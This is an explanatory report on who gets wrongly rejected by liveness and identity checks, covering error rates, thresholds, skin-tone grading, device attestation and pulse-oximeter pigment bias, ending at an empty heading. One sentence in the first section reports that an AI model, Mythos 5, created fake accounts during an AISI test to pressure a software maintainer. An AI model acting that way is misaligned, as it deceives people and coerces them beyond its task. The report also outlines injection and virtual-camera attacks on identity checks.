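# Who gets wrongly rejected by liveness and humanity checks as AI agents impersonate people

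## What liveness and humanity checks decide, and how their errors are counted

Many banks, websites and government offices now ask new users to take a photo or short video of their face with a phone. Software then decides whether it shows a live person or a fake, such as a printout, a screen or a mask. Engineers call this liveness detection, or presentation attack detection (PAD). Some fakes pass, and some real people are rejected as not live even when they use their own phone in decent light and follow the instructions.

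A false rejection occurs when a real, entitled person is refused at any step of a check, of which liveness detection is only one. Services often combine liveness detection with other tests and give a single result, such as "we could not verify you", so the applicant cannot tell which test caused the rejection.

### Four questions

A service that wants to know whether a user is "real" may be after any of these:

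- Liveness: is this a live human?
- Identity: is this the person on the document?
- Uniqueness: is this someone who has not registered already?
- Responsibility: is a human responsible for this account?

The answers can easily differ for the same person. A man who borrows his brother's passport is alive but is not the person on the document. A woman who opens a second account under her own name passes on liveness and identity but fails on uniqueness. If she then lets an AI agent run the account, she is still responsible for it, though she is absent for most of its activity. Puzzle tests and personhood credentials (digital tokens that prove their holder is a person without revealing who) don't check an identity document at all.

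Demand for such checks has grown because software can now pass for a person in places where nobody used to check. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts left more than 1,700 comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, according to the forum's moderators, whose complaint Retraction Watch covered in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a detection test would give, because nobody had asked users to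 look for AI, and anyone who suspected it may not have said so. Between 9 and 18 percent of the AI comments, depending on how the researchers had set up the models, earned the forum's mark for a changed mind, compared with 3 percent of comments by humans.

A liveness check at sign-up would have let these accounts through, because the researchers could have shown their own faces. They also reviewed every comment before it was posted. Only a uniqueness check would have hindered them, by limiting each researcher to one account.

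In the second case, no human was behind the accounts. During a July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer but caused no real-world harm, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026).

### One selfie check, from capture to decision

A bank might use a selfie and a passport to check that an applicant is live and is who they claim to be. Its app opens the front camera and shows an oval on the screen for the applicant to fit their face inside. Software looks for a face and tests whether the picture is sharp, bright and large enough to use. If it never gets a usable picture, the check ends before liveness is tested.

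A passive liveness check analyses a photo or clip without requiring the user to do anything. An active check requires the user to move or follow instructions, or uses changing light from the screen. Some systems add remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), which measures the pulse from small colour changes in video of the skin. These methods usually produce a score that is higher the more the image resembles a live person. The operator sets the threshold score needed to pass, and raising it stops more fakes but also rejects more real people.

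These checks assume that the picture came from the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a fake video into the software in place of the camera's signal, so there is no paper edge or screen glare to find. Services need separate defences against this, such as tests that the phone and app are genuine.

The applicant then photographs the passport. Software reads the text, looks for signs of tampering and cuts out the portrait. A face matcher turns the portrait and the selfie into two lists of numbers and computes how similar they are. This similarity score has its own threshold. Some services also compare the selfie with the faces of everyone already registered, to check whether the applicant is registering twice. Finally the system combines the results into a yes, a no, a request to try again or a referral to a human reviewer.

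Nothing in this sequence touches responsibility. An applicant can pass every step and hand the account to a piece of software the same afternoon.

### The error rates

Each step has its own error rates, and the liveness step has two. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people whom a liveness check wrongly classifies as fake. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that it wrongly accepts. Both come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2020), discussed below, follows this standard.

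The matching step has a different pair of errors. A false non-match occurs when the software fails to recognise two pictures of one person as the same person. A false match occurs when it takes two people for one. A failure to enrol happens before either, when the system never obtains a usable record of the person. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of genuine users that a complete identity check rejects, whatever the cause.

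In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 genuine applicants, and its testers also try 200 fakes and 1,000 live impostors who hold somebody else's passport.

| Error | Counted among | Wrong results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to enrol | 1,000 genuine applicants | 20 never give a usable picture | 2.0% |
| BPCER | 980 live people who reach the liveness step | 49 called fake | 5.0% |
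| False non-match | 931 people who reach the matching step | 28 not matched to their own passport | 3.0% |
| FNR | 1,000 genuine applicants | 97 refused in all | 9.7% |
| APCER | 200 fakes | 8 accepted as live | 4.0% |
| False match | 1,000 live impostors | 1 matched to another person's passport | 0.1% |

The service could truthfully advertise a BPCER of 5 percent while nearly twice that share of honest people leave without an account. The BPCER also leaves out the 20 people who never gave a usable picture, because it is calculated only from the 980 who remained. If those 20 were all among the 100 oldest applicants, one in five of the oldest would be unable to open an account, and the BPCER would not show it.

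Capture fails often enough to worry about. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) used pictures of 333 volunteers from 11 commercial face-capture systems. One picture per volunteer per system would have made 3,663 face images, but the test produced 3,324, and every system failed to capture at least one volunteer. In *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion*, a paper from Google, Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues (2024) list failure to capture and failure to enrol fingerprints among the problems older people may have. They suggest that phones should offer a second biometric as a fallback, which cheaper phones often lack.

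The same error rate can also come from different patterns of failure. A BPCER of 5 percent might mean that everyone fails one attempt in twenty, at random. Three attempts would then be enough for almost everybody, because the chance of failing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. But it might also mean that the same 50 people in every 1,000 fail each time, because of a scar, a tremor or a poor camera, and no number of retries helps them. This second pattern is the more serious one for the question of who gets wrongly rejected. Only repeated attempts by the same people can reveal it, because a test that allows one attempt per person gives 5 percent in both cases.

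The effect of a false match depends on the type of check. When a bank compares a selfie with a passport, a false match lets an impostor in and a false non-match keeps an honest person out. A uniqueness check searches for a newcomer among everyone already registered, so a false match can keep an honest person out as a supposed duplicate. This risk grows with the number of people registered. If one in every 10,000 comparisons produces a false match and the comparisons are independent, a newcomer to a register of 1,000 people has nearly a 10 percent chance of being falsely matched with someone.

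The comparisons between a newcomer and the people already registered are not quite independent. All five commercial face-matching algorithms that Howard and colleagues examined gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people who shared a sex and a race. An iris-matching algorithm showed no such effect. So with a face matcher, the chance that a newcomer is refused as a duplicate depends partly on who registered earlier, and it is higher for someone who joins a register full of people of their own sex and race. Grouping by sex and race accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the scores.

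### A gap in scores and a gap in outcomes

Two groups can get different scores from a check and still have the same rejection rate. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey of the field, credits Howard's group with the terms for this distinction. Differential performance is a difference between groups in the distribution of scores, and differential outcome is a difference in error rates at a specific threshold. If the pass mark is 50, and one group scores between 80 and 95 while another scores between 60 and 75, the gap in scores is large but nobody is rejected. The gap is still a warning, because if the operator raises the pass mark, people in the lower-scoring group will be rejected first.

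Experts in the field insist on distinguishing differential performance from outcomes. One respondent to the survey in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021) wrote that "in some cases differential performance may not impact outcomes". Applicants experience the outcome, or differential error, which is a difference in error rate between groups at the threshold in use.

Fang and colleagues applied both terms, which came from face matching, to liveness detection. They describe their study as the first analysis of demographic bias in PAD for any part of the body. They used pictures of eyes, and the fakes were textured contact lenses, which hide the wearer's own iris pattern. They compared men with women because their data had too few people in other groups, and tested three detectors on 500 live images of each sex.

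The oldest method, which detects texture patterns that engineers specified by hand, wrongly classified 155 of the men's live images and 213 of the women's as fake. Those are BPCERs of 31.0 and 42.6 percent, a clear differential outcome. (The paper's text gives 21.85 percent for the men, but that is the average of their BPCER and APCER.) One of the two neural networks rejected no live images of either sex, but it still showed a difference in performance, because its scores for live and fake eyes were closer together for women than for men.

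Any harm from that network would have to come from the fakes it accepted. It accepted 16 percent of women's fakes (21 of 130) and 12 percent of men's. At the men's rate, it would have accepted about 16 of the women's fakes, and chance could easily produce that difference, so this is weak evidence that the network protects women less. The gap was much larger when Fang and colleagues trained the same network only on men, with 71 percent of women's fakes accepted and 18 percent of men's. When they trained it only on women, it accepted all of the men's fakes. For this detector, the training images seem to have mattered more than anything about women's eyes.

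In the same experiment, the researchers set thresholds so that only 0.01 percent of fakes would pass on a set of practice images. On new images, between 8 and 13 percent passed, depending on the detector. The error rate a vendor promises for a threshold applies to the images used to tune it, and may differ for a new population with other phones.

An evaluator can also unintentionally hide a differential outcome. Suppose the evaluator sets a separate threshold for each group, so that one impostor in 10,000 gets through in each, and then compares how many honest people are rejected. The rejection rates may be equal, but the real service applies one threshold to everybody. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) warns that results at group-specific thresholds can make a system look fair when it is not. Any comparison between groups therefore needs to use the service's actual threshold. NIST, the US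 standards agency, had already reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

### Grading skin

Counting errors by group requires sorting people into groups. This is fairly easy for age and sex but harder for skin tone, which matters a great deal for checks that measure light reflected from the face.

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the scale dates from 1975, when doctors needed to choose doses of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin. Types V and VI came later. Many researchers now use the scale as a colour chart, which *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* lists as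 an incorrect use. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, was designed as a colour chart with ten shades, and a person picks the nearest by eye.

The third method is a calculation. An instrument measures the colour of the skin, and two of its readings go into the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = (180/π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Here L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is the position between blue and yellow. Lighter skin has a higher ITA. At a b* of 15, skin with an L* of 65 has an ITA of 45 degrees, and skin with an L* of 35 has an ITA of −45 degrees.

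An ITA, measured in degrees, is up to a point more reliable than a choice of swatch, but it depends on the instrument. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial instruments. Each instrument gave nearly the same reading twice in a row, and the two ranked people in much the same order. But one gave readings almost 36 degrees darker than the other on average. In the most extreme case, its reading put a participant who had reported type I skin, the lightest, in the range for type VI. Comparisons within a study can still hold because everyone is measured with the same instrument, but comparing ITAs across studies is risky.

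Auditors often have only recorded pictures, and as *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* points out, nobody can take spectrophotometer readings after the fact. Grading skin from the pictures is a poor substitute for those readings. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, computed the lightness of the same faces in photographs taken with assorted cameras on different days. Values for a single person spanned 38 or 39 units on average, about three times the average difference between the Black and the White volunteers. With one camera, fixed lighting and a correction for a grey background, lightness in the photographs had a correlation of 0.92 with readings from a skin colour meter, compared with 0.45 for the assorted photographs.

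The remaining option is race, which researchers favor because it is already in the records. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* calls self-reported race and ethnicity misleading proxies, citing the wide range of skin tones within Black and Asian Indian communities. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time.

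However, among the 345 people in the 2021 study, race predicted measured skin lightness better than the Fitzpatrick scale did. Race alone accounted for 72 percent of the variation, and self-reported Fitzpatrick type for 48 percent. The sample, though, consisted only of 181 Black and 164 White volunteers at one American test site. A two-way label works well when a sample has two groups whose skin differs a lot on average, and it would be much less useful in London or São Paulo. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the Fitzpatrick scale than for using race.

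A simulation in the same paper gives a better reason for caution. The researchers made up face-matching scores that depended on age, sex and the colour meter's reading of skin lightness, but not on race. They then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to identify which factors drove the scores. With the colour meter's readings, it picked lightness in 97 percent of the runs and race in 17 percent. When lightness was taken from the assorted photographs instead, it picked race in nearly every run and lightness in only 29 percent, so it wrongly attributed an effect of skin lightness to race. An engineer who believed that result might collect more training faces when the problem was the camera's exposure.

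Much of the medical evidence on skin and light has this weakness. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* reviews 23 studies of the devices' oxygen readings, 13 of which classified skin pigmentation by race.

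## How better AI fakes push up false rejections

As AI-made fakes become more lifelike, liveness checks score them higher and more of them pass. An operator who raises the threshold to keep fraud at its old level will also reject more live people.

### An invented example

Suppose a liveness check scores live people from two groups, A and B, as well as fakes. The numbers here are invented. Each set of scores follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the scores lie within one point of the average. Group A averages 3, group B averages 2.5 and the fakes average 0. The check rejects any score below 1.5.

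At this threshold, 6.7 percent of fakes pass. The check rejects 6.7 percent of group A, whose average is 1.5 points above the threshold, and 15.9 percent of group B, whose average is only 1 point above it.

Then better software raises the fakes' average to 0.5. If the operator does nothing, 15.9 percent of fakes will pass. To get back to 6.7 percent, the operator has to raise the threshold by the same half point, to 2.0.

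| | Fakes average 0, threshold 1.5 | Fakes average 0.5, threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted (APCER) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Group A rejected (BPCER) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Group B rejected (BPCER) | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Gap between the groups | 9 points | 15 points |
| B's rejection rate divided by A's | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| B's pass rate divided by A's | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The live people have not changed, but the check now rejects group A at group B's earlier rate and rejects nearly a third of group B's applicants.

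Whether the check has become less fair depends on the measure. The gap between the groups' rejection rates has grown from 9 to 15 percentage points, but the ratio of those rates has fallen from 2.4 to 1.9, because A's rate more than doubled while B's nearly doubled. An auditor could report an improvement using that ratio, but would have to report a decline using the ratio of pass rates. The gap is the most useful of the three measures for judging harm, because it shows how many more people are rejected from one group than from the other. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the check used to reject 92 more from B than from A, and it now rejects 150 more.

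Raising a threshold never reduces the number of live people a check rejects, whatever the shape of the distributions, but it doesn't always widen the gap between the two groups' rejection rates. In this example, the gap peaks at about 20 points when the threshold reaches 2.75, halfway between the two groups' averages. Beyond that it shrinks, because the check is rejecting large parts of both groups.

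### Retries

If each try is independent, allowing three tries at the threshold of 2.0 leaves 0.4 percent of group A and 2.9 percent of group B rejected. The gap narrows to 2.5 points, but B's rate is now about seven times A's.

Attackers can also retry, and those working in private can do so with little effort, according to the survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022). A fake with a 6.7 percent chance of passing on each try has a 19 percent chance of passing at least once in three. To bring that back to 6.7 percent, the operator would have to raise the threshold again, to 2.5. Three tries at 2.5 reject 2.9 percent of group A and 12.5 percent of group B, so both groups are still much better off than with a single try at 2.0.

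Someone with a lasting problem, such as a scratched lens, might score 1.0 on average, with the same variation as everyone else. A check that allows one try at a threshold of 2.0 rejects this person 84 percent of the time, and one that allows three tries at 2.5 does so 81 percent of the time. The higher threshold needed to allow retries nearly cancels out their benefit for this person.

The model of phone and the lighting can cause lasting problems too. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, ran nine commercial passive checks on pictures of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1 percent of live people. In a nearly dark room, one system rejected 66 percent of the pictures from an iPhone 14 but 4 percent of those from a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light, its rate rounded to zero for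 both phones. Someone who retries that system with the same iPhone in the same dark room faces the same problem, and would do better to switch on a lamp. The test took one picture per volunteer for each phone and setting, so it did not measure retries. One of the nine systems stayed under 3 percent throughout, which suggests that darkness need not cause many false rejections. But all three phones were fairly expensive models, and cheaper cameras may well do worse.

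### Several steps in a row

Better fakes can also raise false rejections even if thresholds stay the same, because operators respond by adding steps. If failures at each step are independent, three steps that each reject 5 percent of genuine applicants together reject 14 percent (1 − 0.95³ = 0.143). Five such steps reject 23 percent.

Official rules allow totals of this size. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) let the automated inspection of identity documents reject up to 10 percent of genuine ones. A service that rejects the full 10 percent, then 5 percent of the remaining applicants at liveness and 5 percent of the rest at face matching, turns away about 19 percent of honest applicants. The guidelines also require services that check people remotely to test whether the picture comes from a genuine camera and to analyse it for signs of forgery, and honest applicants can fail either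 check. But NIST also requires services to measure how often their automated image analysis wrongly flags genuine pictures, and recommends human review to catch its mistakes.

Small differences between groups grow when people must pass several steps in a row. If each of three steps rejects 5 percent of one group and 8 percent of another, the three together reject 14 and 22 percent, and the gap widens from 3 points to 8.

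The steps are probably not independent, since a poor camera can spoil both the liveness test and the face match. If the failures overlapped completely, three steps that each reject 5 percent of people would all reject the same 5 percent. Far fewer people would be rejected than if the steps were independent, but if the operator fixed one step, those people would still fail the other two.

### How common the attacks are

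The more fakes operators receive, the more pressure they face to tighten their checks. Official bodies agree that criminals increasingly use deepfakes (AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people) against identity checks, but these bodies say little about how often this happens.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, has received substantially more reports from banks of suspected fraud with deepfake media since 2023, according to The Paypers' *FinCEN warns financial institutions of deepfake media fraud schemes*. The criminals mostly altered or invented identity documents, so much of this pressure falls on document checks rather than liveness checks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, describes deepfakes as once rare and now increasingly prevalent. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* draws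 its evidence from cases provided by national authorities. In one jurisdiction, criminals merged stolen identity details with their own to open bank accounts and get past face recognition. These cases show that the attacks work at least sometimes, but an operator would also need to know how often they work to set a threshold.

The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in its report for 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those figures cover AI scams in general, including fake social profiles and cloned voices used to deceive people directly.

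*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) gives reasons not to assume the worst. It reviewed deepfake harm from 2022 to 2026 and found that most of it consisted of sexual images made without consent, scam calls with cloned voices and emotional manipulation. Its sources included crime complaints, victim surveys and news reports, which would probably miss many attacks on banks' selfie checks, because the victim may not know that somebody has opened an account and the bank has little reason to publicise it. The findings are therefore better evidence about where deepfakes hurt people than about how often banks receive them.

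The tools on sale in early 2025 were also weaker than their advertising might suggest. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools and eight video-injection tools that people discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swappers worked in real time, and only three of those could feed their output straight into a verification app. Common faults included late responses to instructions and mismatched lighting. Most of the injection tools seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably. The assessment of the face-swappers relies on the tools' own documentation, which presumably overstates what they can do. But it is more than a year old, and the researchers expected better face swaps and more injection attacks.

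Companies that sell defences publish the most dramatic figures. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) dates the surge to the second half of 2025. A rise of that size could mean 10 attacks becoming 125, or 10,000 becoming 125,000. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that deepfake detections at Entrust, another vendor, rose 165 percent in a year. Some of that rise could come from better detection, because a vendor can count only the fakes it catches.

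Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that the security vendor Group-IB recorded 8,065 injection attempts against one lender's liveness check between January and August 2025. That is about 33 a day, which would equal a third of the daily applications at a lender that receives 100, but less than 0.1% at one that receives 50,000.

The share of fakes among applicants also affects how many of the rejected are real people. In the invented example, with the first threshold of 1.5 and live applicants split equally between groups A and B, about half of those rejected are real if one applicant in ten is a fake, rising to 92 percent if one in a hundred is. An operator who assumes that a rejected applicant is probably a fraudster could be badly wrong, and can't tell without knowing the share of fakes.

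### Checking the device instead of the face

An injection attack can defeat even a very good face classifier, because the injected video may be a recording of the real customer. Attackers commonly use a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a physical camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions of this attack. In the simpler one, the program plays prepared images or video. In the other, a real camera films the attacker and software swaps in the victim's face in real time, so the fake can respond to instructions.

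Operators therefore look for signs that the picture did not come from a real camera in an ordinary phone. Controls that would meet NIST's requirement include detecting virtual cameras, emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer) and jailbroken devices, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. NIST recommends but does not require device attestation.

Attestation relies, roughly, on a secret key that the phone's hardware protects and that neither the owner nor an app can read. When a bank's app asks for proof, the phone uses the key to sign a statement about its condition, including whether it is running an operating system the manufacturer approved. The bank verifies the signature and decides whether to continue. On Android, apps can leave much of this work to Google's Play Integrity service, which returns a verdict on the phone.

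The bank still has to choose which verdict to require, much like setting a threshold. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the strictest verdict requires security updates from within the last year. Even some rooted phones, whose owners have taken full control of the system, can pass the most lenient one, but then Google cannot guarantee that the phone is not acting as a proxy for a virtual one. A bank that wants strong protection against injection will tend to choose the strictest verdict, and an honest customer whose phone stopped receiving updates two years ago will fail it.

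Such customers are unlikely to be a random selection. Kleidermacher and colleagues list several ways poverty and location can leave a phone without updates. Cheap phones may lack the storage to install them, poor connections make downloads unreliable, and people may hand down or resell a phone after its maker has stopped supporting it. The Google team identified these risks by reasoning about users' circumstances. These risks make it likely that strict device checks reject poorer people more often, but they don't show how many are rejected.

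People who share a phone may also be wrongly rejected. FATF lists the use of one device by different customers as a warning sign of fraud, which is sensible because a fraudster may open dozens of accounts from one handset. But in a survey of 2,000 people in each of eight countries, Kleidermacher and colleagues found that 73 percent of smartphone users in India shared a phone with someone in their household, compared with 8 percent in Japan. A rule allowing only one customer per phone could therefore shut out far more legitimate customers in India than in Japan.

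The best-documented exclusions affect people who replace their phone's operating system, often for privacy or to keep using an old phone. Many users of modified Android systems could not use banking apps because their phones failed integrity checks, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026). GrapheneOS is a version of Android built for security, so the check can reject a phone that is safer than many that pass. Its developers favour hardware-only attestation, which would let each app maker approve GrapheneOS without asking Google or a group of phone manufacturers.

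The same dispute arose over the European Union's age-verification app. Developers objected that a plan to rely on Play Integrity would exclude GrapheneOS and LineageOS, another alternative Android, and would require users to have a Google account, heise online's *Too much Google* reported. Scytales, the company building the app, has since said that its integrity checks will not depend on Google or Apple, according to Biometric Update's *EU age verification app integrity checks won’t depend on Google, Apple*. So at least some of these exclusions result from a choice of supplier rather than a security requirement.

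The BPCER excludes all these people because the app turns them away before the camera opens. Liveness tests that a laboratory runs on its own new phones will never include them.

A gentler option is to use the phone's motion sensors during the selfie. A hand-held phone moves slightly, whereas an emulator may produce no movement and a phone on a mount may stay suspiciously still. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes this as an additional signal, but its tests are early and don't amount to a full evaluation under the European standard for injection attacks. Users wouldn't have to do anything extra, and the check might work on older phones. But it could wrongly flag an honest person who props the phone on a table or fixes it to a wheelchair, so it would be unwise to reject anyone on this signal alone.

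### Better classifiers and a missing measurement

If the detector stays the same, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better detector can reduce both. Suppose engineers improve the check in the invented example so that live people in both groups score a full point higher, while the improved fakes still average 0.5. At a threshold of 2.0, the check again accepts 6.7 percent of fakes, but it now rejects only 2.3 percent of group A and 6.7 percent of group B, which are both lower rates than before the fakes improved.

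A liveness check can reject few real people and still catch most fakes, at least of some kinds. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that one passive system in a US government test rejected under 0.5 percent of live people and accepted 1.7 percent of fakes, while none of the other 11 met the limit for accepted fakes. The organisers had described the threat as photographs, screens, masks and similar techniques, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. Kimery (2026) reported only in September 2026, in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, that the programme was turning explicitly to deepfakes. This system's result is therefore strong evidence about fakes held up to a camera but weak evidence about injected video.

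A better detector may also help one group more than another. If only group A gets the extra point, perhaps because the new training pictures mostly show people like them, the check rejects 2.3 percent of A and still rejects 30.9 percent of B. If the groups are the same size, the overall rejection rate falls from 23 to 17 percent. The vendor can fairly call that progress, but the gap between the groups nearly doubles, from 15 to 29 percentage points.

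The net effect of these forces in live services is unknown. No operator appears to have published its false rejection rate before and after tightening its checks, so the increase is a prediction based on how thresholds and chained steps work. It would also be hard to measure, since operators tend to tighten checks during an attack, when rejections would rise anyway because more of the applicants are fakes. To separate false rejections from correct ones, an operator would have to invite a random sample of the people it rejected to prove who they are in some other way, both before and after the change.

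## What pulse oximeters show about skin pigment and optical sensing

Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, use light to measure blood through the skin, and so do liveness checks that look for a pulse in face video. Researchers have compared oximeters on light and dark skin for about four decades, and their results give good reason to suspect that pigment could affect cameras too. But oximeters and cameras can fail in different ways, so the cause of the oximeter errors matters.

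### From light to an oxygen reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs much more red light when it has no oxygen attached. In the near infrared, just beyond what the eye can see, the difference is smaller. An oximeter therefore has two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red at about 660 nanometres and one infrared at about 900, which shine through the finger to a detector on the other side.

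Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the arteries, and slightly less light gets through. The signal for each colour has a small pulsing part (AC), which comes from arterial blood, and a large steady part (DC), which depends on everything else in the way, including skin and bone. The oximeter divides the pulsing part by the steady part for each colour, then divides the red result by the infrared one:

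R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_ir / DC_ir)

When arterial blood loses oxygen it absorbs more red light, so the red pulse grows and R rises.

The formula alone doesn't give an oxygen level. To find the link, manufacturers test volunteers who breathe air with more and more nitrogen, while researchers record R and take blood from an artery. A laboratory instrument measures the true saturation of each sample, which is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Engineers then fit a calibration curve to the results. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give it as a straight line:

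Reading = C1 − C2 × R

With round values of 110 and 25 for the two constants, an R of 0.5 gives a healthy reading of 97.5 percent, and an R of 1 gives 85 percent, which is dangerously low.

### Why melanin should cancel out

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs red light about 2.7 times as strongly as infrared, according to a formula that Blaney and Fantini (2026) use in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*. In theory this difference doesn't affect R, because melanin sits in the outer skin and doesn't pulse. For example, if it blocked half of the red light, it would halve both the pulsing and steady parts of the red signal, and their ratio would stay the same.

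| | No melanin | Melanin that passes 50% of red and 80% of infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Red, steady part | 1,000 | 500 |
| Red, pulsing part | 10 | 5 |
| Infrared, steady part | 1,000 | 800 |
| Infrared, pulsing part | 20 | 16 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 97.5% | 97.5% |

### Why it doesn't cancel out in practice

The cancellation is exact only if each light source emits a single wavelength. An oximeter's LED emits a band roughly 20 to 50 nanometres wide, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in that band. The red light that gets through therefore has a longer wavelength on average. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this light, so the red pulse shrinks relative to the steady part of the signal, R falls and the reading rises.

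In another example with invented numbers, the red LED emits equal amounts of light at 640 and 680 nanometres. The patient's blood is low on oxygen, and the pulse is 2.0 percent of the steady light at 640 and 1.4 percent at 680. Without melanin, the detector measures a red pulse of 1.7 percent, the average of the two. If the infrared pulse is also 1.7 percent, R is 1 and the reading is 85 percent. If melanin passes 20 percent of the light at 640 and 30 percent at 680, more of the remaining red light is at 680, where the pulse is weaker. The average drops to 1.64 percent and the reading rises to almost 86 percent, although the blood is the same. In well-oxygenated blood, the pulse is nearly equal at both wavelengths, so the error mostly disappears.

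Pologe, You and colleagues tested this explanation with nail polish in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025). They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide painted with the polish in the path of the light. Like melanin, the polish absorbs more light at shorter wavelengths. An ordinary LED oximeter read too high with the painted slide, especially when the blood had little oxygen. A laser oximeter, whose red light spans less than one nanometre, gave the same readings with the polish as without it.

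They then tested nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. On average, one LED oximeter read 3.3 points too high on dark skin and 1.0 on light skin, and another read 3.1 points too high on dark skin and 2.3 on light skin. The laser devices were within 0.3 points for both groups. The test was small, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the laser design. But Blaney and Fantini, at Tufts University, reached a similar conclusion through simulations, in which the correct calibration curve depended on melanin with LEDs but not with lasers.

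Wide-band light is probably only part of the explanation. Light scatters in a finger and reaches the detector by many paths, and pigment can change how much of that light passes through pulsing blood. In *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, which simulates light travelling along random paths, the calibration curve shifted for darker skin even though the model had no wide-band sources. Blaney and Fantini think this shift may come from some of the model's assumptions, such as counting blood in the veins as part of the pulse, but they also think it could add to the effect of wide-band light.

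Melanin is also spread unevenly through the skin. Benner and colleagues argue that a slight movement of the clip therefore changes R, especially on darker skin, so readings there vary more as well as being higher on average. Weak blood flow, which cold fingers or low blood pressure can cause, adds to the problem because the pulsing part of the signal shrinks and noise makes up a larger share.

A single calibration curve can't fully correct for melanin in everyone, because people have different amounts of it. About 85 percent of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, according to Benner and colleagues, so the curve fits light skin best. If most volunteers had dark skin instead, the oximeter would read too low on light skin. Recruiting more varied volunteers makes the error easier to find but doesn't remove it for everyone.

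### Hidden low oxygen in hospital patients

Laboratory researchers had reported the bias by 2005, but it drew wide attention only during the covid pandemic, when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They searched hospital records for oximeter readings between 92 and 96 percent and checked how often a blood sample showed a true saturation below 88 percent. At the University of Michigan, it did for 12 percent of measurements in Black patients and 4 percent in White patients. In a second group, from several hospitals, the figures were 17 and 6 percent, according to a summary by the University of Washington's Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

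The study is strong evidence of a problem but weak evidence about its cause. AONL's *Study*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, points out that a reading and its blood sample could be up to 10 minutes apart. A patient's oxygen level can change in that time. The records gave patients' race, not their skin tone. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* adds that the researchers pooled readings from many manufacturers' devices. The percentages also depend on how many patients were short of oxygen. If a larger share of the Black patients were, even an unbiased oximeter would have produced a higher percentage for them.

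Race can also be a misleading proxy for skin pigment. The same Masimo paper cites a study of covid patients whose true saturation was between 85 and 89 percent. Oximeters read 5.8 points too high on average for Asian patients, 3.9 for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. If melanin alone caused the error, Black patients would probably have had the largest error.

### Two studies that measured skin

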